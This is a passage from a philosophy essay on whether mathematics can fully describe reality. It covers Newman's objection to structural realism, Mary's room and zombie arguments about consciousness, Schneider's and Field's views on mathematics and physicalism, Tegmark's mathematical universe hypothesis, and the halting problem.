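Philosophers usually state Newman's point with a device that Frank Ramsey invented in 1929. Write a theory as one long sentence Θ. Some of its terms, O₁ to Oₙ, stand for things people can observe, and others, T₁ to Tₘ, for things they can't:

Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

To get the Ramsey sentence, replace every term for something unobservable with a variable, and say that there is something that fits:

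∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

"Radium atoms emit alpha particles, which make the counter click" becomes "Things of some kind emit things of another kind, which make the counter click." The words "counter" and "click" stay because people can observe counters and their clicks.

Jeffrey Ketland sets out the result in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013). A theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model (a mathematical arrangement that satisfies it) that gets everything observable right and contains the right number of unobservable objects. The sentence therefore has to be correct about everything people can observe, but beyond that it specifies only the number of objects. Ketland calls it a mistake to say, as philosophers often do, that a Ramsey sentence specifies only how many things there are.

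Structural realists believe that science reveals the structure of the unobservable world and not its nature. They have several replies to Newman:

- Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, argues that critics find the view trivial only because they ignore the central role of observation in science. Ketland's complaint still applies to this reply, since someone who believes only in what can be observed could accept nearly all of a Ramsey sentence.
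- According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, other philosophers would keep words such as "extended" that apply to both visible and invisible things. The hidden objects would then really have to take up space.
- Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest counting only relations that are natural or have causal significance, which would exclude the relation between letters of different alphabets. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that even then the Ramsey sentence is an implausible candidate for a theory's structural content.
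- Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative, and that they may be the most anyone can hope for.

The appeal to causal relations is closest to what physicists mean. When they say that electrons repel each other, they are making a causal claim, not claiming that some set of pairs exists. But causation isn't a notion of pure mathematics. A defender who relies on it admits that mathematics alone cannot express the universe, and that some words in the description must get their meaning another way.

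### Defining everything by what it causes

Goff (2017) takes up this admission in *Is it a Problem that Physics is Mathematical?*, a reply to a paper by Susan Schneider. He uses Newman's objection to argue that no purely mathematical description can entirely capture concrete reality. He thinks physicalists can avoid this problem by stressing that physicists also describe causes and laws. But that commits them to causal structuralism, the view that a physical thing is nothing more than its place in a network of causes. Goff argues that this view leads to either a vicious regress or a vicious circle.

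Mass, for example, is what makes a thing resist forces, and a force is what accelerates things that have mass. These definitions are circular. If a physicist instead explained mass by its effects on a second property, that property by its effects on a third, and so on forever, the explanation would never reach anything that people understood without a further definition.

Circles of this kind can be harmless. In the equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, x depends on y and y depends on x, but together they determine that x is 3 and y is 2. David Lewis showed in 1970 how to define all the unfamiliar terms of a theory at once in this way. The method doesn't always give a unique answer, since x + y = 5 and xy = 6 give the numbers 2 and 3 but don't determine which is x. It also works for equations because we already know what numbers are, and Goff worries that causal structuralists have nothing to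 put in their place. They can explain well how we can identify mass, but he is asking what mass is.

### Relations all the way down

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross deny that structure needs anything non-structural added to it. They defend a form of structural realism on which structure is the basic reality, not just all that people can know. They also hold that a relation is more than a set of pairs, and that structure includes facts about what could and must happen, so they think Newman's objection does not apply to their view.

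Critics such as Anjan Chakravartty reply that relations need things to relate. One answer is that whatever stands in a relation always turns out, on closer study, to be a further set of relations. Another comes from quantum mechanics, where two electrons can be in a state in which their spins are certain to be opposite along any direction, although neither has a definite spin of its own. Describing each electron separately would not give us that relation, so not all relations can follow from the properties of individual things.

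That example shows that some relations are basic, but not that everything is a relation, because the electrons might also have natures of their own. Bas van Fraassen objects that if there is only structure, nothing distinguishes a physical world from a piece of pure mathematics. Ladyman and Ross decline to say what makes the world's structure physical, because they think nothing more can be said about it.

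If structure is all there is, then there are no hidden natures for physicists to miss. But toothaches exist, so the way they feel would have to be part of the structure too. Premise 3 of the structure argument is that it isn't, and defenders of the premise support it mainly with two thought experiments.

### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson introduced the knowledge argument in 1982. In it, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything about the physics and biology of colour vision from black-and-white books and screens. Then she walks out and sees a ripe tomato.

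1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact, which is what it is like to see red.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that is not a physical fact.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis denied premise 2. They held that Mary gains abilities, not information. She can now recognise red at a glance, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill that no book could teach.

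Mary surely gains these abilities, but it's doubtful that they are all she gains. Michael Tye pointed out that people can see far finer differences of colour than they can remember. While Mary looks at the tomato, she knows what its exact shade is like. A minute later she may be unable to imagine that shade or to pick it out from a very similar one. So she seems to have known what the shade was like without ever having the ability to recall or recognise it.

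Another reply grants that Mary learns something but denies that she learns a new fact. In *Phenomenal States* (1990), Brian Loar argued that people have special concepts of their own experiences, called phenomenal concepts. Someone usually has to have an experience to acquire the phenomenal concept of it, perhaps because the brain reuses the experience, or a copy of it, when the person thinks about what it was like. Mary already knew about a certain brain state under its scientific name when she was in the room, and now she can also think of that state as "this". John Perry's shopper made a similar discovery when he realised that he was the person with the torn sack of sugar, and his discovery did not add a fact about the supermarket.

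The comparison with a map shows that someone can learn something without learning a new fact, so Mary's surprise doesn't by itself establish a non-physical fact. But it doesn't show that Mary's case is the same. While it is easy to see why a map leaves out "you are here", it is much less clear why a complete science of the brain should leave out what red looks like.

Jackson himself gave up the knowledge argument in the late 1990s, partly because of the argument from talk about experience. He still thought that if physicalism is true, someone who knew enough physics could in principle deduce what seeing red is like, but he no longer thought this was impossible. In *Mind and Illusion* (2003) he argued that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way. When Mary sees the tomato, her brain represents it as having a certain property, and she mistakes this for contact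 with a special quality of the experience itself. On this view she enters a new kind of state and gains the abilities that Lewis described, but her strong impression of learning a new fact about the world is an illusion.

### Whether zombies are possible

Zombies, the physical duplicates without experience, also feature in a direct argument against physicalism. Let P stand for all the physical truths about our world, and Q for some truth about experience, such as "someone is in pain". Chalmers's argument can be put like this:

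1. "P and not Q" is conceivable, in the sense that no amount of reasoning would uncover a contradiction in it.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is possible, then pain is a non-physical fact and physicalism is false.

Premise 1 requires more than the ability to picture zombies. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof can seem to conceive of a largest prime number, although the idea contains a contradiction. Nobody has fully reasoned through the physics of a brain with 86 billion neurons, so a physicalist can say that the idea of a zombie also contains a contradiction, which nobody has found. Chalmers answers that more physical detail would only give us more structure and change, which is the structure argument again.

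Other physicalists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Saul Kripke argued that because water is H₂O, it could never have been anything else, even though the alternative once seemed conceivable. Someone who thinks they are imagining water without H₂O is imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Kripke himself did not think this explanation works for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

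Phenomenal concepts offer a reply to Kripke's point. If people think about pain with a concept that has no logical connection to their scientific concepts, they will never find a contradiction in "P and not Q", even if pain is a brain state and zombies are impossible. Chalmers posed a dilemma for this reply in 2007. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate that lacks these concepts, then physics doesn't explain them. If zombies would have them too, the concepts can't explain why people know what pain is like and zombies don't.

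A physicalist can answer the second half of the dilemma by denying that there is any such difference to explain. If pain is a brain state, a physical duplicate of a person in pain is also in pain. Chalmers would say that this assumes physicalism, but the physicalist is only defending the view here, and Chalmers has to show that it's false. The dilemma therefore seems to show that people will go on finding zombies conceivable, not that zombies are possible.

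Illusionists go further and reject the description of experience on which the argument depends. Daniel Dennett, and later Keith Frankish, who named the view in 2016, denied that experience has the private, ineffable qualities that zombies are supposed to lack. In their view, people's brains misrepresent their own states as having such qualities. Illusionists therefore have to explain why brains do this, which is a task for psychologists and neuroscientists.

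The usual objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. Someone who seems to be in agony is in agony. Frankish replies that by "seem" he means only that the brain represents itself in a certain way and makes the person judge and react accordingly. This position is consistent and gives illusionists a straightforward answer to Mary, zombies and premise 3 of the structure argument. Its serious drawback is that they have to deny what many people consider the most certain thing they know.

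Most philosophers do not think zombies are possible. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 37 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 16 per cent that they are inconceivable, and 24 per cent that they are possible.

### Experience as what fills the structure

Russellian monists such as Goff think both thought experiments rely on a mistaken idea of what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as three claims: physicists describe only structure and change, things that philosophers call quiddities underlie that structure, and quiddities help make up consciousness.

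Panpsychists think quiddities are simple experiences. Others think quiddities form experiences only in the right arrangement, as meaningless letters form a word. Some Russellian monists also count quiddities as physical, since physical things are made of them. On this version, Mary's books left out part of the physical truth because no black-and-white book could convey it. People who think they are imagining zombies are imagining creatures that share our structure but have different quiddities, or none. Such creatures might be possible even if physicalism is true.

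On this view, experience has the causal role that Goff claimed for it against Carroll, and there is something that has the structure mathematics describes. The view's greatest difficulty is the combination problem. William James argued in 1890 that it seems possible for any group of minds to exist without forming a further mind. Even if every electron in a brain had a tiny experience, it would still be unclear why there was also one person with a headache.

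The physicist Rodolfo Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, looks for an answer in quantum mechanics. Two entangled electrons with opposite spins together have a property that neither has alone, and describing n entangled particles can require 2^n numbers. Gambini proposes that when particles become entangled, their primitive points of view merge into one. He admits that his case depends on finding robust entangled states in the brain that affect when neurons fire. Even if neuroscientists found such states, this would explain why the brain has properties as a whole, but not yet why any of those properties is an experience, such as a headache.

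### Whether experience is itself a structure

Premise 3 might also be false because what an experience is like is a matter of structure. Colour is the usual test case. People find orange more like red than like green. If researchers collect enough such judgments and treat dissimilarity as distance, they can draw a map of colours. The pure hues form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

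A simplified map of colour similarity might put red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Neighbours are √2 apart and opposites are 2 apart. If we rotate the map a quarter turn, red moves to where yellow was, yellow to where green was, and so on, but every distance stays the same. Someone who had only the distances could not tell which point was red. Two people could agree on every judgment of similarity while one saw yellow wherever the other saw red.

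Real colours are less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for instance, so a person whose yellow and blue were swapped would give some unusual answers. In a study published in 2025, Genji Kawakita, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues collected similarity judgments for 93 colours. They then had a computer match one group's similarity map to another's using only the distances between colours, without colour labels. The computer matched the colours correctly when both groups had typical colour vision, but not when one group had atypical colour vision.

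This makes it less likely that people with typical vision see wildly different colours, but it does not prove that they see the same ones. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, point out that matching similarities are necessary for two people to have the same experience, but aren't direct evidence that they do. For example, the twelve notes from C up to B also form a circle, since the next note after B is another C. Twelve evenly spaced hues have the same pattern of neighbours, but hearing a C is nothing like seeing red. A more detailed map would reveal differences between notes and hues, but it is an open question whether any map could be detailed enough to leave only one possibility.

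Tsuchiya and the mathematician Hayato Saigo have appealed to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from a branch of algebra called category theory. Roughly, it states that an object's relations to all the objects in a system determine the object, apart from differences that don't affect those relations. If experiences form a system of this kind, red's relations to all other experiences would identify it. But the lemma applies only once someone has specified the objects and the relations between them. A researcher could use it to work out which place red occupies in the system of colours, but not to show that the system consists of colours.

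Newman's objection therefore applies to experience as well. Any set of colours can be given a huge number of mathematical structures, most of which have nothing to do with how colours look. In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argue that earlier definitions allowed incompatible structures to count as structures of the same experience, and let researchers create new ones just by redefining terms. On their definition, a structure belongs to experience only if something in the experience corresponds to it. If a map places orange between red and yellow, for example, the person must experience something that corresponds to "between". This excludes arbitrary structures, but nobody can apply the definition without already knowing what the experience is like.

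Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, makes the boldest claim. Its defenders hold that all quality is structure, and that every experience is identical to a particular structure of causes and effects within the brain. Hendren and colleagues, who include Tononi, want to describe what an experience is in itself, whereas maps of similarity describe how it compares with others. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) applies this method to the experiences of space, time and objects. Someone reading a sentence, for example, experiences the words as lying side by side on the page and each word as lingering for a moment as the next arrives. The researchers list such elements and the relations between them, then ask what pattern of causes could match them and what kind of system could have that pattern.

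The method is most convincing for space, where the experience clearly has parts that overlap and contain one another. It has made the least progress on the redness of red, which Hendren and colleagues acknowledge is notoriously hard to break down by introspection, though they hope maps of similarity will help. But redness is the sort of quality that Caplan, Jackson and Chalmers say physicists leave out.

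Suppose the researchers succeed and publish an exact structure for the experience of red and the matching structure in the brain. Mary could study both in her black-and-white room. If she could work out from them what the tomato would look like, premise 3 would be false, and capturing the structure would capture the experience. If she still had to go outside to find out, Tononi could say she lacked only a phenomenal concept, and Chalmers could say she lacked a fact. The published structure would be the same in both cases, so it could not show which of them was right.

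## Whether mathematics is itself something non-physical

Numbers do not seem to be physical. Nobody can weigh the number 7 or damage it. If physicists can't express the universe without numbers, then step 1 of the four-step argument may bring in the kind of thing that step 2 is supposed to rule out.

Philosophers call a thing abstract if it exists outside space and time, never changes and has no effects. Numbers are the standard example, while teaspoons and electrons are concrete. A common view is that everything is either abstract or concrete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001).

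### Schneider's problem for physicalists

In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider argued that physicalists owe an account of mathematics and don't have one. Schneider, in *Idealism, or Something Near Enough*, illustrates the problem with a cup of cappuccino. The coffee is warm and bitter because of its atoms, and the atoms behave as they do because of their particles. Physicists describe the particles as ripples in quantum fields, which they explain mathematically. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

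1. Physicists individuate the most basic physical things by their mathematics.
2. Whatever individuates a thing belongs to its nature, unless someone can show otherwise.
3. Mathematical objects seem to be abstract.
4. So the most basic physical things seem to be at least partly abstract.

Schneider agrees with most physicalists that mathematics only describes the universe, and that the universe doesn't consist of numbers. But she thinks they have to justify this view by explaining, without relying on minds, what mathematical statements are about, and she rejects each explanation they might give.

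The philosopher Gerald Vision replied that, with few exceptions, what distinguishes a thing from others is a poor guide to its nature. For example, a passport number identifies one person among billions but is not part of that person.

Schneider means something stronger than picking out. On one theory of personal identity, an adult is the same person as a certain child if a continuous chain of memories and intentions links them. If that theory is right, the chain makes the adult that person and doesn't just help others recognise them, so it is reasonable to count the chain as part of the adult's nature.

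It is doubtful that numbers are part of what physical things are. Mount Everest is about 8,849 metres high, or 29,032 feet. The number depends on the unit and the mountain doesn't, so neither number can be part of what the mountain is. Physicists choose units for electrons too. Their success shows that they can pick out electrons mathematically, but Schneider's argument needs the stronger claim that numbers are part of what electrons are. Goff shares her worry about mathematics but disagrees with her about its source, and he bases his own version on Newman's objection.

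All this favours the ordinary view that mathematics only represents the physical world. But some numbers stay the same when the units change. Everest is about one and a half times as high as Kilimanjaro, whether people measure in metres or feet. A physicalist still has to explain what physical fact "one and a half times" represents.

### Mathematics as a useful story

Fictionalists say there are no numbers. On their view, "1 + 1 = 2" is untrue for the same reason as "Commander Data was on the Enterprise", since neither Data nor the number 2 exists. They can still call "7 is odd" right and "3 is even" wrong, because only the first is true in the story that mathematicians tell. Mathematicians can't tell the story however they like. Mark Colyvan, whom Schneider quotes, compares them to Tolkien, who had to keep the last book of *The Lord of the Rings* consistent with the earlier ones.

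Schneider thinks physicalists can't accept this account, because stories depend on minds. If a human story makes particles what they are, and particles make up human minds, the explanation is circular. She also objects that, on this account, even the laws of a completed physics would be untrue, since physicists state them in mathematics.

The charge of circularity seems mistaken. Someone who calls his uncle a Scrooge is using a character Dickens invented, but the uncle would be just as mean if Dickens had never written. Physicists could likewise use an invented number to describe an electron's mass without the mass depending on the invention. The circularity arises only if the invented mathematics helps make the electron what it is, which is the doubtful part of the original argument. Fictionalists also don't have to say that mathematics is about ideas. Balaguer, in *How to Be an Anti-Platonist*,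 rejects the view that "3 is prime" describes an idea in a particular person's head.

The objection about untrue laws is harder to answer. A fictionalist can compare the laws to the sentence "The average family has 1.9 children". No such family exists, but the sentence conveys something true about real families. In *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist too*, Leng distinguishes two ways of developing this idea. The "hard road" first requires stating scientific theories without mathematics. On the "easy road", which Leng prefers, scientists keep the mathematics, and fictionalists believe only what the theories imply about physical things.

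The easy road saves physicalists a great deal of work, but it leaves them unable to say exactly what they believe. They can restate the sentence about the average family by counting families and children, but it is much less obvious how to restate a law of physics without referring to mathematical objects.

### Field's physics without numbers

Hartry Field took the hard road in *Science Without Numbers* (1980), where he rewrote Newton's theory of gravity without referring to numbers. Berntson (2021), in *Nominalism and Immutability*, shows how the method works on a simple statement. Imagine four evenly spaced particles in a row:

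a — x — b — c

The statement is "a and b are twice as far apart as b and c". With numbers, one would measure two distances and divide. Field's method uses only the relations "between" and "as far apart as". In those terms, the statement becomes "There is something, x, for which all of the following hold":

- x is between a and b.
- a and x are as far apart as x and b.
- x and b are as far apart as b and c.

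The new version only compares gaps, which someone could do with a piece of string. It doesn't mention the number two or any distance in metres.

Without particle x, b is still between a and c, and the two remaining gaps are still unequal. But the same would be true if the longer gap were between b and c. The particles alone no longer determine which gap is twice the other, although this matters physically because it affects which particles gravity brings together first.

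Field solves this by treating the points of spacetime as real, concrete things. There is then always a point halfway between a and b, whether or not it contains a particle, and this point can serve as x.

Field regarded numbers as a shortcut. If a bowl contains two apples and three pears, we can use arithmetic to conclude that it contains five pieces of fruit. We can reach the same conclusion more slowly by logic alone, starting from "there is an apple, and another apple, and no further apple" and a similar sentence about the pears. Field argued that any conclusion about physical things that we reach using mathematics already follows from the physical part of a theory.

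Schneider likes this programme but doesn't think physicalists can rely on it. In string theory and loop quantum gravity, two leading attempts to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, spacetime is supposed to arise from something more basic. If spacetime points helped make strings what they are, spacetime would arise partly from itself.

No experiment has confirmed either theory, and physicists disagree about what they imply. Panov (2025), in *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions*, agrees that smooth spacetime appears only at large distances in loop quantum gravity, but complains that books on string theory start with strings moving in a smooth spacetime without explaining what that spacetime is. Field's method also doesn't depend on spacetime as such, only on there being plenty of concrete things with non-numerical relations among them. In causal set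 theory, for example, the basic things are events, some of which come before others, and "before", like "between", is not a numerical relation.

Quantum mechanics is a more immediate difficulty. David Malament pointed out in 1982 that physicists state many theories in terms of a space of possible states, and Berntson finds it unclear at best whether the points of such a space are concrete. Field showed that numbers are dispensable in one important theory. His result makes it more plausible that numbers only represent physical facts in other theories, but philosophers would have to repeat the work for each one.

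### Mill's piles and Plato's numbers

John Stuart Mill thought mathematics was about ordinary physical things. On his view, "2 + 2 = 4" is the very general law of nature that anyone who adds two objects to a pile of two will have a pile of four.

Schneider objects that pebbles can't help make particles what they are, because particles make up pebbles. If the objects in the pile are basic particles, the account identifies particles by reference to particles. Both points again assume that mathematics makes particles what they are. Her other objection, which doesn't need that assumption, is that Mill's law already refers to *two* objects and to *adding* them, so it relies on the idea of number instead of explaining it. Mill's account also may not provide enough numbers, because physicists use infinitely many and there may not be infinitely many objects to pile up.

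Platonists think that numbers exist independently of people but not in space or time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* explains. Their best-known argument comes from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, who argued that physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them, and that the same theories require numbers, so anyone who believes in electrons should also believe in numbers.

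A physicalist can be a Platonist, but Schneider thinks the drawbacks are too great. The world would then contain abstract things as well as concrete ones, which is another form of dualism, and physicalists could no longer claim to have the simplest theory. If basic physical things were partly abstract, it would also be a mystery how they cause anything.

D. Gene Witmer, in *Platonistic Physicalism without Tears* (2017), accepts that the basic entities are abstract but argues that this is consistent with physicalism and that none of Schneider's problems is serious. Schneider's argument about simplicity, at least, looks weak. A dualist who writes a law connecting brain states to the intensity of pain also needs numbers, so numbers add as much to dualism as they do to physicalism.

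Schneider answers that dualists, who already treat minds as basic, can instead say that mathematics depends on minds without going in a circle. She prefers panprotopsychism, on which the basic things in physics have features that are not experiences but can combine to form them. She proposes that these features make the statements of mathematical physics true. It is hard to see how they could, since the ingredients of experience don't seem any better suited than ordinary physical objects to making an equation true. Vision thinks that panpsychism and its variants have problems at least as worrying as those of standard physicalism. Schneider also notes that people can reject physicalism and still be computationalists about the brain, so her argument doesn't directly threaten step 4.

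### Whether numbers matter to the mind–body problem

If Platonists are right, numbers are non-physical things. It would not follow that there are non-physical facts in the sense that matters to step 2, which are facts that could have been different without any physical difference. The fact that 7 is prime could not have been different at all.

Arithmetic supervenes on the physical, but this doesn't show that numbers are nothing over and above the physical. Because arithmetic could not have been different, it supervenes on anything at all, including the position of one teaspoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicalists usually say that mathematical items are physical or at least bear an important relation to the physical. If Platonism is true, "everything is physical" is false as it stands, and physicalists need to restrict it to concrete things.

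But the restriction doesn't weaken their position in the dispute about minds. Closer to Truth's *Montero's Incomplete Post-Physicalism* quotes Barbara Montero's suggestion that the mind–body problem is really about whether the mental is fundamentally non-mental. Montero and Papineau discuss a related proposal to read "physical" as "non-mental". Platonists don't think numbers are mental. So even if Schneider were right that the basic physical things are partly abstract, a mind that arose from them would still arise from something non-mental, which dualists about experience deny.

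A dualist can fairly cite numbers as a precedent, since a physicalist who accepts them can't reject experiences merely for being non-physical. But the dualist still needs a separate argument for non-physical experience. The usual reason to believe in numbers is that physicists can't do without them, and no equation in physics requires irreducible experiences.

### From describing the universe to being it

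Some physicists deny that there is any division between an abstract mathematics and a concrete universe. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, argues that the universe doesn't merely have a mathematical structure but is one. His argument has four steps:

1. There is an external physical reality that is completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of it must therefore make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that lack human concepts such as "particle" and "observation". Tegmark calls such concepts "baggage".
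3. A description without baggage can mention only abstract entities and the relations between them, and this is what mathematicians mean by a structure.
4. Two structures with exactly the same pattern of relations are one and the same, so the universe is a mathematical structure.

Tegmark illustrates a description without baggage with the rules for adding even and odd numbers. A light switch follows the same pattern:

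| Even and odd numbers | A light switch |
|---|---|
| even + even = even | leave it, then leave it = leave it |
| even + odd = odd | leave it, then flip it = flip it |
| odd + even = odd | flip it, then leave it = flip it |
| odd + odd = even | flip it, then flip it = leave it |

If we treat the words as mere labels, the two columns describe the same structure, which mathematicians call the group with two elements. Nothing else about the columns matters mathematically.

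Yet someone who flips a switch twice is not adding odd numbers. The switch has wiring and a plastic cover, which the table leaves out. Tegmark can reply that a complete description would include these as further relations, leaving nothing to distinguish the universe from the mathematical structure.

Tegmark argues that the universe is a mathematical structure, relying on the rule that two structures with the same pattern are identical. The rule holds for structures because, by definition, they have no features except their pattern. To apply it to the universe, Tegmark must already assume that the universe has no other features either. If matter has an intrinsic nature, or if the hurt in a toothache is more than a pattern, then the universe *has* a mathematical structure without *being* one. Tegmark also infers that a reality independent of humans must have a complete description in purely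 abstract terms, but it could be independent of humans without having one.

Tegmark identifies the universe with the structure that equations describe, not with the equations themselves. Some critics object that a recipe is not a cake, but this only distinguishes a description from what it describes, which Tegmark already does. They need to argue that there is more to the universe than structure.

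Tegmark dismisses this possibility. He argues that any extra properties would have no observable effects, so a theory that included them would fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that scientific theories be testable. But that requirement doesn't favour Tegmark's view either. He predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities, and someone who thinks that the universe merely has a mathematical structure would predict the same, so no observation could tell the two views apart.

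Panov reaches a similar point by a different argument. Existing theories are approximate models, but a final theory would leave nothing out, so Panov thinks one of its solutions would be identical with reality. To him, it is not obvious that reality would then be mathematical. He suggests that the final theory might instead concern a new kind of object, neither physical nor mathematical, that separates into physical reality and ordinary mathematical models at low energies. It is hard to know what such an object would be.

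### Three physicists disagree

The physicist Roger Penrose drew a triangle in which matter embodies mathematics, minds arise from matter, and mathematics is a product of minds. The three seem to depend on one another in a circle. Hut, Alford and Tegmark (2005) debated which of the three links to give up in *On Math, Matter and Mind*.

Tegmark denied that mathematics arises from minds, because he thinks mathematical structures exist whether or not anyone discovers them. Alford accepted that mathematics arises from minds but denied that matter arises from mathematics. Hut doubted that matter, mind or mathematics was fundamental and expected a future science to unify them in a way nobody can yet imagine.

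Alford argues against Tegmark largely from history. Physics and mathematics have both changed in ways earlier generations could not have foreseen, so there is little reason to think either is approaching a final form. If mathematicians adopt whatever methods physicists need, the claim that the final laws will be mathematical has little content. Aaronson similarly complains that people can describe anything mathematically. Alford also doubts that aliens would share our mathematics, since they might compute millions of examples of Fermat's last theorem and consider it proven.

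Tegmark replied that these are limits on what humans know. The integers are well defined even though nobody has used most of them, and nature follows some laws whether or not anyone finds them. This is a good answer to the argument from history, but it doesn't address Alford's further complaint that nothing changes when Tegmark calls people "self-aware substructures". Alford compares this to replacing "it is dark in here" with "I have few visual sensations".

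Hut accused Tegmark of a category mistake. A particular chair exists and differs from chairs in general, but Hut said he had never come across a particular triangle that existed in the way a chair does. Tegmark answered that the whole universe is a single structure that contains every particular object. That explains how one chair can differ from another, since each has its own place in the structure. It is less clear that it explains how the universe differs from a universe in general. Two pairs of people can play exactly the same chess moves and still have played two games. Likewise, if there could be two universes with exactly the same structure, neither could be that structure. Tegmark has to say that two such universes are impossible, and his reason is step 4 of his argument.

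The three did agree that non-physicists should be deeply suspicious of anyone who claims to speak for all physicists on these matters.

### Whether Tegmark's view is physicalism

In some respects Tegmark is as strict as any physicalist. He compares the history of a simple universe to a tangle of spaghetti, where each strand is a particle's path through space and time. An observer is a thick bundle of strands that stores and processes information. In *On Math, Matter and Mind*, he says that an infinitely intelligent mathematician could deduce the minds of the universe's inhabitants from its equations. On this view, nothing mental is basic, and no mental fact could differ unless the mathematical structure did.

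But on Tegmark's view, nothing concrete is basic either. Most physicalists try to explain numbers in terms of a physical world, or deny that numbers exist, while Tegmark explains the physical world as a mathematical structure that exists outside space and time. He accepts the conclusion that Schneider thought would embarrass physicalists. His view is best understood as physicalism about minds combined with Platonism about everything, and whether to call the the combination physicalism is mostly a matter of terminology.

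The mathematical universe hypothesis gives little support to step 2 under either name. Tegmark believes that consciousness is how information feels when a system processes it, but he says that nobody has proved this, and his hypothesis doesn't prove it either. Someone who doubts that a pattern could feel pain will have the same doubt if the universe itself is a pattern.

### What the view implies about gods and ghosts

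Tegmark also claims that every mathematical structure exists in the same sense as our universe. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that this defeats most arguments for God's existence. Nobody would need a God to explain why the laws of physics allow life, because some structures have such laws and only those contain living observers. Alexander adds in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* that nobody would need a God to make a possible universe real either, because on this view possibility and existence are the same.

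The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied with several arguments for God that the view does not address, including those from consciousness and moral knowledge. Alexander conceded that he had been sloppy to write "most". A believer can also accept that mathematical truths are eternal and conclude from this that God exists. Leibniz thought that these truths had to exist in an eternal mind, and that this mind was God's.

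Tegmark's collection of universes includes a world in which spells work if that world has a consistent mathematical description. Bentham's Bulldog raised a similar problem about worlds that are just like ours until a second from now, when they turn to jello. Alexander answers by giving simpler universes more weight, which would make such worlds improbable. But he admits that nobody has found a neutral way to measure simplicity. Someone could design a programming language in which a single bit stands for the whole Harry Potter universe.

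These worlds may not contain anything supernatural in Carrier's sense. Tegmark's structures could include the rule for the kitchen ghost's anger, A, but the word "anger" is baggage. Without it, A is only a number that goes up and down, and nothing makes it a feeling. Tegmark's universe has no basic minds because he allows only patterns in its description.

The same restriction causes trouble for Alexander's account of experience. He suggests that people are conscious because the plan of their possible world describes them as conscious, just as unicorns have one horn although there are no unicorns. But a plan without baggage can't contain the word "conscious". Either experience follows from the pattern alone, which Chalmers and other critics deny, or someone has to add it separately, and then the plan is no longer purely mathematical.

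## Whether a mathematical universe must be computable

Step 3 of the argument is that the mathematics of physics is computable, meaning that a Turing machine can work it out to any required precision. This does not follow from step 1, because mathematicians can define exact functions that no computer can calculate.

All but a tiny portion of functions are uncomputable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we could arrange all programs in a numbered list. But no numbered list can contain every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, because we can always define another that differs from the first function on the list at 1, from the second at 2, and so on. So there are more functions than programs.

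Nobody can define most of these functions either, since a definition is also a finite string of symbols. To separate step 3 from step 1, we need a function that is clearly defined but uncomputable.

### The halting problem

The halting problem supplies one. The task is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof that no program can do this goes back to Turing's work of 1936:

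1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program p, D uses H to check whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D loops forever. If H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

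If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show that. But a program that is still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

Suppose a universe consists of a single digit that follows this function. All the programs that need no input are numbered, and the digit at second t is 1 if program number t eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is a short, exact law that fixes every event in the universe's history, so the law reading of step 1 is true there. But no computer could predict the whole history, so step 3 is false. Whether our universe is computable therefore depends on its laws.

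### Two theses about computation

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached separately in 1936, is that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following a finite list of clear instructions. Logicians have never found a counterexample. But the thesis is about what people can calculate with pencil and paper, and it implies nothing about what waves or atoms can do.

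The physical Church–Turing thesis is a claim about nature. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, distinguish three versions:

- **Modest:** no physical computing device can compute anything that a Turing machine can't.
- **Bold:** a Turing machine can simulate the behaviour of every physical system to any required precision.
- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can also answer every question about that behaviour, including whether the solar system will remain stable forever.

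Step 3 corresponds to the bold version. Copeland and colleagues consider it an open empirical question, though they know of no evidence against it.

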